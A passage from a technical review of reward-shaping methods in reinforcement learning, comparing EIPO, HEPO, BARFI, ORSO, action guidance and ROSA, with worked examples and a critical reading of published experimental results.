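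These guarantees concern the best possible bonuses, so they are stronger than a guarantee of reaching a stationary point. But both algorithms plan with a known environment and known rewards, and they assume the agent responds perfectly. If the principal and such an agent had the same rewards, the principal would have no reason to offer bonuses, because the agent would already choose the best policy for both. ROSA's two agents share the environment reward, so its Shaper is useful only to a Controller that hasn't yet learned to respond perfectly.

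## How can the original reward be kept in charge without an invariance proof?

ROSA as published doesn't meet the conditions of its own invariance proof, and most methods that choose rewards by task performance have no such proof. A designer can still limit the added reward's influence on the Controller, most simply by giving that reward a small weight. Other methods measure the true return during training and use it to adjust the added reward.

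### Why one weight doesn't fit every task

Designers usually train the Controller on R + βF, where β ≥ 0 is a fixed weight. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that β is typically tuned by hand, although its best value may vary with the task, the stage of training and the state.

Suppose a Controller can take a direct route to the goal, with a true return of 0.80, or wander through side rooms first, with a true return of 0.20. The direct route collects 0.5 in added reward and wandering collects 3.0.

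| β | Direct route | Wandering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 1.70 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 3.20 |

The preferred policy flips where the gain in added reward makes up for the loss in true return:

β = (0.80 − 0.20) / (3.0 − 0.5) = 0.24.

A designer might therefore choose β = 0.2. If the next task's goal reward is a tenth as large, the flip comes at β = 0.024, and a Controller trained with β = 0.2 gets more reward by wandering. If the goal reward is ten times as large, β = 0.2 is safe, but the added reward may be too small to help.

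There is a general limit on the damage. Let J(π) be the true return of a policy and H(π) its added return. If π maximises J + βH, and π* maximises J alone, then

J(π*) − J(π) ≤ β × [H(π) − H(π*)].

If the bonus is between 0 and 1 at every step and γ = 0.99, the bracketed term can be as large as 100. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 0.1 then requires a β of at most 0.001.

The limit is more useful when the agent can't collect the added reward over and over. *Tev* (2026), which trains agents on long workflows, rewards partial progress with weight λ. Suppose a success earns 1 + λ and a failure earns λ times the fraction completed. A policy with success rate p₁ can then outscore one with a higher rate p₂ only if

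p₂ − p₁ < λ(1 − p₁)/(1 + λ),

and only if its own failures are nearly complete while the other policy's achieve almost nothing. At λ = 0.25, a policy that succeeds half the time could beat one that succeeds 55% of the time, but not one that succeeds 65% of the time. The gap can never exceed 0.2.

A single bonus weight doesn't suit every Atari game. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared PPO on the game score alone with PPO plus an RND bonus, using the bonus weight β that worked best across games. Over 61 games, they estimated a 0.49 probability that the bonus improved on plain PPO. It helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge and hurt in James Bond. Tuning β for each game in a smaller set didn't produce a simple rule for choosing it. A large bonus did better than a small one in James Bond, even though that game is considered easy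 to explore.

### Fading the weight to zero

If the added reward is only needed early on, β can shrink during training until the Controller learns from R alone. *CooT* (2025) describes this for Overcooked, a cooking game in which agents earn the environment reward only by delivering a finished soup. The rewards for intermediate steps don't exist at test time, so training phases them out. *AtomicRL* (2026) also phases out added rewards in robot manipulation, because keeping them may dilute the signal from success and draw the policy towards local gains.

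Fading out the added reward often works better than keeping its weight constant. In *ICPO* (2025), which tested this in language-model training, every decay schedule did better than none, and raising the weight gradually before lowering it helped further. Chen and colleagues' version of RND with a fading bonus also outperformed the original RND. In the games where exploration matters most, however, its mean normalised score was 384, against 427 for the constant-bonus version it was built on. The confidence intervals run from about 85 to over 750, so this is weak evidence that fading lowers scores.

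Once β reaches zero, the objective is the original one again, but the policy may not recover, as happened with the looping agent that stopped learning when its bonus disappeared. In the two-route example, if β decays linearly from 1 to 0, the objective favours wandering for the first 76% of training. If the goal is worth a tenth as much, that rises to almost 98%. By then the Controller may hardly ever try the direct route, so the designer has to find a suitable schedule instead of a suitable weight.

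Some methods fade the added reward according to what the agent has learned instead of how long it has trained. *LaGEA* (2025), which shapes robot training with feedback from a vision-language model, applies the added reward only on failures and lowers its weight as the success rate rises. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* recommends bonuses that vanish on their own once the agent understands the local dynamics. How the weights should change over training remains an open question, and *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses evolutionary search to look for schedules.

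### Making the true return a constraint

EIPO (Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization), the method that Chen and colleagues propose, adjusts the balance according to measured performance. It asks for the policy that maximises the mixed reward among those that are also optimal for the environment reward:

maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) = max J,

with any fixed β already included in H. If the solver could enforce this constraint, the added reward would only break ties between optimal policies. The best true return is unknown, though, so EIPO trains a second policy, π_E, on the environment reward alone and uses its return as the standard.

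A multiplier, α, turns the constraint into part of the reward. The mixed policy trains on

(1 + α)R + F,

and α changes according to

α ← α − η × [J(mixed policy) − J(π_E)],

where η is a step size. When the mixed policy earns less than π_E, α rises and the environment reward counts for more. When it earns more, α falls, but never below zero, so the original β remains the upper limit on the bonus.

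In the two-route example with β = 1, suppose π_E has learned the direct route and the mixed policy wanders. The difference in true return is −0.60, so with η = 0.1 each update raises α by 0.06. The direct route becomes the better choice when 1 + α exceeds 2.5/0.6, or about 4.17, which takes 53 updates from α = 0. If the mixed policy then switches to the direct route, the difference is zero and α stops changing.

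The two policies take turns collecting experience, and each learns from the other's runs by reweighting actions according to how likely each policy was to take them. The reweighting works best when the policies stay similar. Sharing experience also means π_E can learn from rewards it would never have found alone. EIPO switches policies when the current stage stops improving its objective, because switching at every iteration hurt performance.

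Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect in a small map with a goal at the top and randomly placed objects along a bottom corridor. The agent with a plain RND bonus stayed distracted by the corridor because the objects never stopped looking novel. Under EIPO, α fell for roughly the first half-million steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps. On Atari, the probability that EIPO improved on plain PPO was 0.65 (confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67), and the probability that it improved on the fading bonus was 0.59. In most games α rose during training, but in some, such as Carnival, it fell late on, a change that a fixed fading schedule would not have made.

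In practice, EIPO only keeps the mixed policy from falling behind π_E. If π_E is stuck on a poor route, the mixed policy can satisfy the test by matching it. If neither policy has reached the goal, both returns are zero and α doesn't change. EIPO also still needs tuning. Chen and colleagues used one starting value of α for all 61 games, but the gains were less consistent when they tried a different exploration bonus with the same settings.

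HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization), a successor to EIPO, changes the standard of comparison. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025) argue that a policy trained on a sparse reward alone is usually too weak to be a useful benchmark. They instead require the learned policy's true return to be at least that of a policy trained only on the designer's added reward. Each policy collects half the runs in every iteration and both learn from all of them, so HEPO does not need EIPO's rule for taking turns.

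Lee and colleagues report that HEPO outperformed PPO on standard robot benchmarks and could reach expert-level performance with rewards written by non-experts. They also found that methods with invariance guarantees often did worse than simply maximising the added reward.

HEPO's constraint is much weaker than EIPO's, however. In the two-route example, the benchmark policy, trained only on the added reward, wanders and earns a true return of 0.20. A mixed policy that also wanders satisfies the constraint, and its score of 3.20 on J + H makes it the solution to HEPO's problem. The constraint can't rule out a harmful behaviour that the benchmark policy has learned. It therefore doesn't explain on its own why HEPO does well with poorly written rewards, and those results are evidence about how training tends to go.

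*ConTrack* (2026) trains simulated hands to follow recorded motions, using a mix of task and style rewards. A controller raises the weight on the task reward when the normalised task return is too low and lowers it when the return stays above a threshold. Instead of a benchmark policy, the method uses the highest return so far as its standard. This takes little computation, but the standard is low if the agent has never performed well.

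### Keeping the added reward away from the main agent

Action guidance keeps the shaped reward out of the main agent's learning, much as PIES keeps advice out of its estimates of the environment return. A helper agent trains on the shaped reward instead. At each step, the program takes the helper's action with probability ε and the main agent's action otherwise. Huang and Ontañón hold ε at 0.95 for a first period, then lower it linearly, usually to zero.

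Both agents learn from the same runs, so the main agent learns mostly from actions it didn't choose. An exact correction would take the ratio of the two agents' action probabilities at each move and multiply these ratios together over the whole run. Over 100 moves, ratios of 1.1 multiply to about 14,000 and ratios of 0.9 to about 0.00003, so the updates would be very uneven in size. Huang and Ontañón clip the ratios as PPO does, which makes learning more stable but introduces some bias.

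The helper still influences which situations the main agent sees, and how much depends on the schedule for ε. In the μRTS task of defeating an opponent, the agent did no better with a short schedule of 1.8 million steps than one trained on the sparse reward, while a schedule of 9 million steps raised the average to between 0.11 and 0.52, depending on whether training skipped batches without reward.

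In the task of building combat units, agents trained on the long schedule kept the helper's habit of harvesting everything before building anything. Agents on the short schedule learned to harvest and build at the same time, though their performance dropped visibly while they were becoming independent of the helper. Huang and Ontañón suggest that longer guidance makes the reward easier to find but leaves the agent more biased about how to earn it.

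### Learning how to blend a designer's hints

BiPaRS learns a weight for a shaping function that someone has written. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, go further with BARFI, which also learns a weight for the environment reward and a term of its own. The Controller trains on

φ₁(s, a) + φ₂(s) · R(s, a) + φ₃(s) · f(s, a),

where f is the designer's hint. The outer learner chooses the φ terms to maximise the true return of the policy that results. If the hint is harmful, it can set φ₃ to zero or make it negative.

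BiPaRS differentiates through one or more of the Controller's updates. BARFI instead lets the Controller train until it settles and asks how the settled policy would move if the reward changed. Let Δ(θ, φ) be the Controller's average update. At the settled point, Δ = 0, and it must still be 0 after a small change in φ, so

dθ/dφ = −(∂Δ/∂θ)⁻¹ · ∂Δ/∂φ.

In the one-move maze, suppose the Controller also receives a reward for randomness with weight τ = 0.5. It settles at θ = D/τ, where D is how much more it earns for going right than left. With D = 0.5, θ is 1 and the Controller goes right 73% of the time. Raising the reward for going right by 0.1 moves θ to 1.2 and the probability to 77%, however many updates that takes. BARFI approximates the inverse matrix so that computation grows only linearly with the number of parameters.

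Many blends may lead to the same best policy, including one that ignores the hint. To favour blends that speed up learning, the outer learner also chooses the discount factor used to train the Controller, and is penalised for a high one. With a discount factor of 0.5, a goal reward 20 moves away is worth only about 0.000002 of its full value at the start, so a sparse reward alone is no longer enough and the outer learner has an incentive to use the hint. The true return still uses the original discount factor.

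Gupta and colleagues tested hints of varying quality:

| Reward | CartPole, good hint | CartPole, bad hint | MountainCar, good hint | MountainCar, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARFI | 487 | 476 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| R + f | 499 | 9 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| f as a potential | 9 | 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

BARFI lost a little performance with the good CartPole hint but avoided the collapse with the bad one. In a grid with a bonus of 50 for entering the centre and 100 for reaching the goal, it learned to penalise the centre, which removed the incentive to circle there.

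The last row of the table is weak evidence about potential-based shaping. The CartPole hints depend on the action. Look-ahead advice is a method for such hints, although Gupta and colleagues say that none is prescribed. It adds γf(s′, a′) − f(s, a) to the reward and adds f back when choosing actions. They used the same reward term but did not add f back, so an agent that followed the good hint at every step received a small penalty each time.

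BARFI makes the true return the outer objective, but this doesn't guarantee the best policy. The derivation assumes that the Controller converges for any reward, and gradient steps on φ may stop at a local optimum. Bahrpeyma groups BARFI with BiPaRS among methods that have no preservation theorem. Like LIRPG, BARFI needs some early successes. It begins with a warm-up on R + f, so a bad enough hint could prevent them.

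### Choosing among candidate rewards

A designer with several candidate rewards could train a policy on each and keep the one with the highest true return. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *ORSO*, treat this as a problem of dividing up a training budget. ORSO (Online Reward Selection and Policy Optimization) starts one policy per candidate and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a candidate, balancing good results so far against the chance that a neglected one will improve.
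2. Train its policy on the candidate reward for a short period.
3. Measure that policy's true return and update the comparison.

At the end, ORSO selects the policy with the highest measured true return. In six simulated control tasks, its policies matched or outperformed those trained with rewards written by experts. With the largest budget, its true return was 56% higher than that of a method that trained every candidate equally.

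Its theoretical guarantee concerns regret, the amount by which a policy's true return falls short of the best achievable, added up over rounds of training. Let n be the number of rounds the best candidate has received and d its total regret divided by √n. With high probability, the regret of every candidate is at most

6d√(n + 1) + a term for measurement error.

Since d√n is the best candidate's own regret, no candidate can lose much more than six times what the best one loses while it learns. But six is a large factor if, for example, the best candidate has fallen short by an average of 0.1 over 1,000 rounds, for a total of 100. The bound for each other candidate is then about 600, so one that falls short by 0.9 every time could take up 667 rounds. The largest budget in the experiments was 1,500 rounds, which leaves only 500 for all the other candidates.

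The bound also assumes that the best candidate is ahead from the first round. The pair of rewards that Zhang and colleagues use to motivate ORSO violates this assumption, because one does better early and then levels off. They further assume that the best candidate's average return never falls, and wrongly call this equivalent to d never rising. A candidate that always falls short by 0.1 has a steady average return, but its d doubles between round 100 and round 400. For d never to rise, the average shortfall has to shrink towards zero, so one of the candidates must already lead to the best policy.

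ORSO therefore protects only the selection. Each policy trains on its candidate reward, and if every candidate favours wandering, ORSO returns the best wanderer.

### What the protection costs

| Method | What it protects | Experience | What the designer still sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading weight | The final objective | No extra | Starting weight and schedule |
| EIPO | A return no lower than that of π_E, if the constraint holds | Two policies share the runs | β, starting α, step size |
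| HEPO | A return no lower than that of the policy trained on the added reward, if the constraint holds | Two policies share the runs | Added reward, starting α, step size |
| Action guidance | The main agent's objective throughout | Two agents share the runs | Shaped reward, schedule for ε |
| BARFI | The outer objective, up to a local optimum | Repeated training until the policy settles | Hint, warm-up, penalty on the discount factor |
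| ORSO | The choice among the candidates | One budget for all policies, plus evaluation runs | Candidates, selection rule, length of a round |

EIPO, HEPO, BARFI and ORSO also have to estimate the true return, which is hardest when rewards are sparse. Reliably distinguishing a 55% success rate from a 50% one takes about 1,600 runs of each policy. Until some policy reaches the goal, the four methods have no difference in return to act on.

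## What do the experiments show?

The claim that a Shaper speeds up learning rests on experiments, because ROSA's proofs don't establish it. Mguni and colleagues tested ROSA in three small mazes and on four standard tasks. They compared it with plain PPO, two exploration bonuses (RND, and ICM, which rewards the agent for errors in predicting the next state) and two methods that learn the added reward by bilevel optimisation (LIRPG and BiPaRS). They report that ROSA matched or beat the best baseline on the four standard tasks. In later tests by another group, plain PPO beat ROSA on half of the tasks.

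### Three mazes

The first maze has an easily reached goal worth 0.5 and a harder-to-reach goal worth 1, and reaching either ends the run. Mguni and colleagues plotted the share of runs that ended at each goal. ROSA's training had a clear turning point, after which the share ending at the lesser goal began to fall and the share ending at the better one began to rise. A heat map shows shaping rewards along the path to the better goal.

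The turning point is what one would expect if the Shaper were steering the Controller. The heat map is weaker evidence, because a Controller that already walks to the better goal crosses the squares on that path more often. A map of the total reward added per square would be darkest there even if the Shaper chose squares at random. Mguni and colleagues don't mention a correction for the number of visits. A map from just before the turning point would show whether the shaping came first.

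The second maze, which McGovern and Barto designed in 2001, has two rooms joined by a gateway. Each step gives a reward of −0.01, except the step that reaches the goal, which gives 1. A run that reaches the goal on its 50th step earns 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, and one that wanders for the full 200 steps earns −2. The penalty is the same everywhere, so it doesn't guide the agent towards the gateway. ROSA solved this maze and the other methods failed. ROSA's shaping rewards were concentrated on reaching the gateway. RND was among the methods that failed, so rewarding novelty directly was not enough here, even though a novelty bonus should also favour the gateway, which leads to an unexplored room.

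The third maze has a large region with no environment reward, away from the goal. Heat maps show that RND rewarded the Controller for exploring this region, while ROSA added almost no reward there. That difference is partly due to RND's design, since it rewards novelty wherever it occurs. The learning curves, in which ROSA outperformed every baseline, are better evidence. ROSA's Shaper also earns a bonus when the Controller enters unfamiliar squares, so it had some incentive to send the Controller into the empty region. Either the bonus faded quickly enough or the Shaper never learned to pursue it. Because the maze's squares are fixed, the experiment doesn't test a bonus that never fades, such as one for random static.

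### Four standard tasks

The four tasks were a sparse version of Cartpole, the Atari games Gravitar and Solaris, and Super Mario, in which the agent can go hundreds of steps without a reward.

ROSA clearly outperformed the best baseline on Cartpole and Gravitar and roughly matched it on Solaris and Super Mario. In Solaris, RND and ICM started well and then deteriorated sharply, while ROSA maintained its performance. This fits Mguni and colleagues' argument for keeping the exploration bonus out of the Controller's reward.

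Mguni and colleagues compare ROSA with BiPaRS only on Cartpole, because BiPaRS needs a hand-written shaping function and they had one only for that task. They name BiPaRS as one of the methods closest to ROSA, so it's a pity that exploration matters less in Cartpole than in the other tasks.

### Removing parts of ROSA

Mguni and colleagues ran most of their ablations, tests that remove or change one component, in a 25-by-25 grid. ROSA learned best when RND supplied the Shaper's exploration bonus, less well with the simple count, and worst with no bonus, but even then it outperformed plain PPO.

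This last result is puzzling because, without the bonus, the Shaper has little to learn from until the Controller finds the goal, and PPO never directly credits it for what the Controller learns. One possible explanation is that an untrained Shaper adds rewards more or less at random, which pushes the Controller's policy in directions it would not otherwise have taken.

ROSA also helped a Controller trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. TRPO did equally well at first with and without ROSA. Plain TRPO then got stuck on a poor policy, while the version with ROSA kept improving.

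ROSA worked well only when the Shaper's switching cost was between about 0.01 and 0.1 per activation (written as −0.01 and −0.1 in the paper). The published objective uses a cost of 1, ten times the top of that range. At a cost of 0.1, ten activations cancel out a goal reward of 1, before discounting. Mguni and colleagues say that the designer must tune the cost for each environment, and they leave the method for setting it to future work. Finding a workable cost may therefore take several full training runs.

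Another ablation removed the switch, so the Shaper had to add reward in every state. In what appears to be the two-goal maze, this version took almost 50,000 more steps to reach an average return of 0.5. A Controller can earn 0.5 by always going to the lesser goal, so the step count measures how soon it learns to reach a goal, not how soon it learns to prefer the better one.

The ablation may also have removed the Shaper's ability to guide the Controller. Mguni and colleagues gave the Shaper a single number to add in their experiments, and adding the same number everywhere gives the Controller no direction. Unless they gave the Shaper more numbers for this test, the 50,000 steps measure what shaping contributes and leave open whether a Shaper learns faster when it can ignore most states.

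Finally, Mguni and colleagues tested whether the Shaper adapts to its Controller. In a corridor with goals worth 0.5 and 1 at equal distances from the start, they compared an ordinary Controller with one whose actions they had made more random. With the more random Controller, the Shaper added large rewards at the start and on the squares below it. They interpret these rewards as counteracting random moves towards the lesser goal. The pattern may also arise because a more random Controller spends more time near the start.

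### Seeds, tuning and what the curves measure

In their account of the experiments, Mguni and colleagues don't give the number of random seeds, which is how many times they repeated each training run with different random choices. This number matters a lot when learning depends on a lucky first success. Suppose two identical methods each find the better goal in half of their runs. With three runs per method, in about one comparison out of eight, one method will succeed three times and the other at most once.

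Tuning is another concern. The published ranges include six values between 1 and 50 for the weight on the intrinsic reward, two for the weight on the environment reward, five for the probability that shaping stops, and eight for the output size of RND. That makes 480 combinations, not counting different values of the switching cost. Mguni and colleagues don't report how many they tried or whether they tuned the baselines as extensively.

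A wider hyperparameter search can make a method look better than it is. Suppose the weight on the intrinsic reward had no effect and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 100 points. The best of six runs, one for each weight, would still beat the average run by about 127 points. Rerunning the best weight with new seeds would remove this advantage.

It's also unclear whether the learning curves show environment reward alone. If they include shaping rewards, part of ROSA's apparent gain could be reward that its Shaper added. This would matter little if the shaping rewards cancelled out, but the published settings clip them, which can prevent that. In the earlier example with the numbers 0, 2, 3 and 0, clipping would add 0.78 to the undiscounted return of a run. The two-goal maze result avoids this problem because it counts arrivals at each goal.

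### ROSA in another group's tests

Ma and colleagues used ROSA as a baseline for ReLara, their method with a separate reward agent. They trained simulated robots to stand, walk or move objects, and a car to reach a flag on a hill. They describe the environment reward as 1 for meeting the objective and 0 otherwise. The table gives the average return over all of training.

| Task | ReLara | ROSA | RND | PPO |
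|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntStand | 28.66 | 3.80 | 4.23 | 4.54 |
| AntSpeed | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| AntFar | 67.77 | 4.71 | 6.66 | 6.33 |
| AntVeryFar | 64.07 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 1.80 |
| WalkerKeep | 77.14 | 32.14 | 44.78 | 33.77 |
| HumanKeep | 160.31 | 152.38 | 159.79 | 138.13 |
| HumanStand | 29.72 | 8.55 | 8.67 | 8.36 |
| RobotReach | 103.56 | 0.27 | 28.18 | 110.44 |
| RobotPush | 58.71 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
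| MountainCar | 0.89 | −0.90 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

ReLara trains its Controller with soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses stored experience, while the original ROSA uses PPO, so the gap between their scores doesn't isolate the effect of the reward agent. PPO is therefore the fairer comparison for ROSA, and it scored higher than ROSA on six tasks, lower on three and the same on one. RND scored higher than ROSA on nine tasks and the same on the tenth.

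ROSA's score in MountainCar is negative, which a reward of 0 or 1 can't produce. The standard continuous version of the task also penalizes the agent for using the engine, and a scaled-down penalty would explain the negative score. If so, ROSA's Controller used the engine heavily through most of its runs and rarely reached the flag.

The same group tested ROSA again in *Highly Efficient Self-Adaptive Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Vo and colleagues, 2024), published at ICLR in 2025. They compared their method, SASR, with ten baselines on 14 tasks, using ten seeds per setting.

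SASR has no second learner. It estimates how often each state has appeared in successful and failed runs and converts these counts into a reward. If a state has appeared in N_S successes and N_F failures, SASR draws a number at random from the distribution

Beta(N_S + 1, N_F + 1),

rescales it and adds it to the environment reward with a fixed weight. For a state that the agent has never visited, the draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5. After 18 failures and no successes, the average is 1/20, or 0.05, so unfamiliar states pay more than ones that have only led to failure. After nine successes and nine failures, the average is 0.5 again, but the standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 to 0.11. The rewards are therefore noisy at first and become more reliable as evidence accumulates. In continuous tasks, where exact states seldom recur, SASR estimates the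 counts from similar states.

Seven of the tasks also appear in the ReLara tests, and ROSA did about as poorly on them as before. The table gives results for the other seven, averaged over 100 episodes played by the final policies.

| Task | SASR | ReLara | ROSA | RND | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobotSlide | 132.3 | 111.6 | 11.2 | 4.8 | 0.2 |
| RobotPickPlace | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
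| Pitfall! | 93.0 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Frogger | 14.2 | 11.6 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 0.0 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 6,737.9 | 2,421.9 | 4,294.4 | 5,494.3 | 0.0 |
| Solaris | 42.1 | 20.3 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| Freeway | 22.4 | 21.5 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 0.0 |

SASR scored higher than ROSA on all 14 tasks, and ReLara did so on all but Montezuma's Revenge. ROSA beat PPO on five tasks, tied on three and lost on six. Against RND, it won on two, tied on three and lost on nine. SASR shapes rewards using only counts, so its success suggests that good shaping doesn't require a second agent, at least on these tasks.

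Most of the reported standard errors are 0.0, even for the score of 6,737.9 in Montezuma's Revenge, where points come in multiples of 100. These errors are very unlikely to reflect the variation between ten training runs, so small differences between scores in the table are not reliable.

Solaris is the only one of Mguni and colleagues' four standard tasks that Ma and colleagues also used, and the results conflict. Mguni and colleagues found that ROSA matched the best baseline, while Ma and colleagues found that it scored 0.1 against 9.8 for RND. The rewards may have differed, since Ma and colleagues say that all their tasks give a reward of 1 only for reaching the final objective. But that description doesn't fit the thousands of points in Montezuma's Revenge, so it is unclear what a Solaris score of 0.1 means.

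Both groups were testing a method of their own, and ROSA can easily do badly in such comparisons because its switching cost has to suit the task. Ma and colleagues give no settings for ROSA in the ReLara paper. For the SASR tests, they report keeping settings the same across all tasks, which would have hurt ROSA if the switching cost was one of those settings. The robot tasks also need continuous actions, such as joint forces, but Mguni and colleagues define ROSA for discrete actions. The poor scores are therefore good evidence that ROSA doesn't work well without tuning, but weaker evidence about how well it works when carefully tuned.

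### Exploration bonuses across Atari

Testing on a few selected games can also make exploration bonuses look better than they are. In 2020, Taïga and colleagues re-evaluated several popular bonuses by adding each to the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and testing it across the Atari collection. The bonuses raised scores in Montezuma's Revenge, but on the wider set of hard exploration games they gave no meaningful gain over taking occasional random actions. On easy games they often did worse. Taïga and colleagues suggest that changes in network architecture may explain much of the earlier progress on Montezuma's Revenge.

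Later results broadly agree. When Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 games, adding the plain RND bonus to PPO was about as likely to lower its score as to raise it. In the SASR tests, RND beat PPO in four of the five Atari games and tied in Pitfall!, but all five have sparse rewards. Bahrpeyma warns that results on Atari and similar benchmarks can make a method look more general than it is when researchers tune it to a small set of tasks.

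ROSA's gains in Gravitar, Solaris and Super Mario also come from a small set of games, and they don't show whether ROSA would lower scores in games that PPO already learns easily. Bahrpeyma also recommends separating tasks that are sparse by design from those that researchers have made sparse by removing rewards. The robot-arm tasks that Ma and colleagues used have sparse rewards by default, but their standing and walking tasks are sparse because dense rewards were removed. Such tasks may keep a smooth structure that a learned reward can exploit, for example when a robot's height rises steadily as it stands up.

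### Separating guidance from extra exploration

Even a large and reliable gain over PPO wouldn't prove that the Shaper guides the Controller. Any added reward can change a stuck policy's actions, and in a sparse task one chance success may be enough for learning to begin. Ma and colleagues attribute part of ReLara's success to early random rewards. In six SASR tasks, they also replaced the random draw with the plain success rate, and performance fell. This fits the idea that noise helps exploration, although they also point out that success rates based on few runs are unreliable.

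Three experiments could separate the two explanations for ROSA:

| Experiment | Result if the Shaper guides | Result if it only adds exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the Shaper with a random one | Learning slows down | Learning is about as fast |
| Give a trained, frozen Shaper to a new Controller | It beats a random Shaper | It does no better than a random Shaper |
| Stop shaping soon after the first successes | Some of the gain disappears | The gain remains |

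A random Shaper should add as much reward as the learned one and differ only in where it adds it. Researchers could record how often ROSA's Shaper turns shaping on and which values it uses, then apply the same values equally often in randomly chosen states. They would need to test one version that makes a new random choice at every visit to a state and another that keeps the same random choice for each state throughout training. Fixed choices can draw the Controller to the same place repeatedly, while rewards that change at every visit tend to average out. In both versions, the shaping rewards would have to cancel as they do in ROSA. Otherwise, the random Shaper might do worse because it changed the task.

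**A frozen Shaper** would test whether ROSA has learned anything that another Controller can use. Researchers would train ROSA, then pair the Shaper with an untrained Controller and stop updating the Shaper. They would need to test copies saved throughout training, because the Shaper may learn to leave shaping off once its original Controller no longer benefits from it. If a frozen copy worked as well as a Shaper that kept learning, its choice of states would be useful but continued adaptation would not.

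Hu and colleagues did something similar with BiPaRS when they restarted a Controller with weights learned in an earlier run. In *Centralized Reward Agent for Knowledge Sharing and Transfer in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2024) train one reward agent on several tasks and reuse it on new ones. They report that its knowledge transfers to unseen tasks, which suggests that a reward agent can learn more than noise. But the reward agent keeps learning on the new tasks, and a frozen test would require switching that learning off.

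Removing the Shaper at different times would show how long the Controller needs it. If the Shaper mainly helps produce the first few successes, the Controller should continue just as well on environment reward alone after that. Near the end of training, a Controller that has learned the task should keep its true return when the Shaper is removed, so a drop would suggest that it had come to depend on the added rewards.

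Ma and colleagues ran a version of this test on ReLara. Using the reward agent only in the first half of training lowered the average return in all ten tasks, and using it only in the second half lowered it further. In AntFar, for example, the average was 67.77 with the reward agent throughout, 40.94 with it only in the first half and 26.49 with it only in the second. Because the scores are averages over all of training, a Controller that starts learning late gets a low score even if it reaches an equally good policy. Training also fluctuated more after the reward agent was removed, so its later rewards seem to do more than help the Controller succeed for the first time.

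Bahrpeyma recommends two further comparisons for any method with a changing reward. The first is with the best fixed potential, which tests whether the reward needs to change at all. In the two-goal maze, this potential could rise steadily towards the better goal. The second starts from deliberately misleading rewards. For ROSA, researchers could train the Shaper to favour the lesser goal and then measure how long it takes to recover.

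These tests would need more runs than is usual in this field. If ROSA solved a maze in 80% of its runs and a random Shaper solved it in 50%, researchers would need about 40 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. With ten runs of each, a typical result would be eight successes against five, and two equally good methods would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

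## Does the method extend to several controllers and to language models that write rewards?

A Shaper can add rewards for a team of Controllers, or for several Controllers that each work on a separate task. The team case needs a different standard from condition C.2, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. A language model can also replace the Shaper and write the reward function as a program.

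### Equilibria instead of one best policy

Suppose two warehouse robots get a team reward of 1 if both go to a heavy crate, 0.5 if both go to a light one, and 0 if they split up. Going to the same crate is a Nash equilibrium for either crate, because a robot that switches alone reduces the reward to 0, but choosing the light crate earns half as much.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* (2011) that potential-based shaping leaves a game's set of Nash equilibria unchanged. When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary single-agent task, where shaping lowers the value of all its policies by the same amount, Φ(s₀). Its best replies to the other agents therefore stay the same, and so do the equilibria, since an equilibrium is a set of policies that are all best replies to one another. The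 argument works even if each agent has its own potential. The 2011 proof assumes that potentials never change, which rules out a Shaper that is still learning, but Devlin and Kudenko removed this assumption in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2012).

The theorem guarantees that the bad equilibrium is preserved as well as the good one. Suppose the light crate is closer, so untrained robots go there 80% of the time. Going to the heavy crate then gives a robot an average reward of 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, while going to the light crate gives it 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so both robots learn to prefer the light crate. The heavy crate is better only if the partner goes there more than a third of the time.

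A potential could add 0.3 for approaching the heavy crate and subtract it one step later. Until their value estimates include the deduction, the robots value the heavy crate at 0.5, so both start to go there more often. Once each goes there more than a third of the time, they no longer need the shaping. But a potential that adds 0.3 for approaching the light crate also satisfies the theorem. It could lead robots that initially choose at random to prefer the light crate, which they would value at 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55, against 0.5 for the heavy one.

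Someone therefore has to know which equilibrium to aim for. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* tested hand-designed schemes in KeepAway, a simulated soccer task. The schemes encouraged players, for example, to keep a minimum distance from teammates or to take on specific roles. Tumer and co-authors later proposed a potential that doesn't require such knowledge. They based it on difference rewards, which measure how much a single agent contributes to the team's performance.

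### LIGS, a Shaper for a team

*LIGS* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) extends ROSA's design to teams. Its Shaper, called the Generator, adds rewards for N Controllers that share one environment reward. At each step, the Generator observes the state and the joint action (all the Controllers' actions together), then decides whether to turn shaping on, with a penalty of 1 per activation. The shaping reward has the same form as in ROSA.

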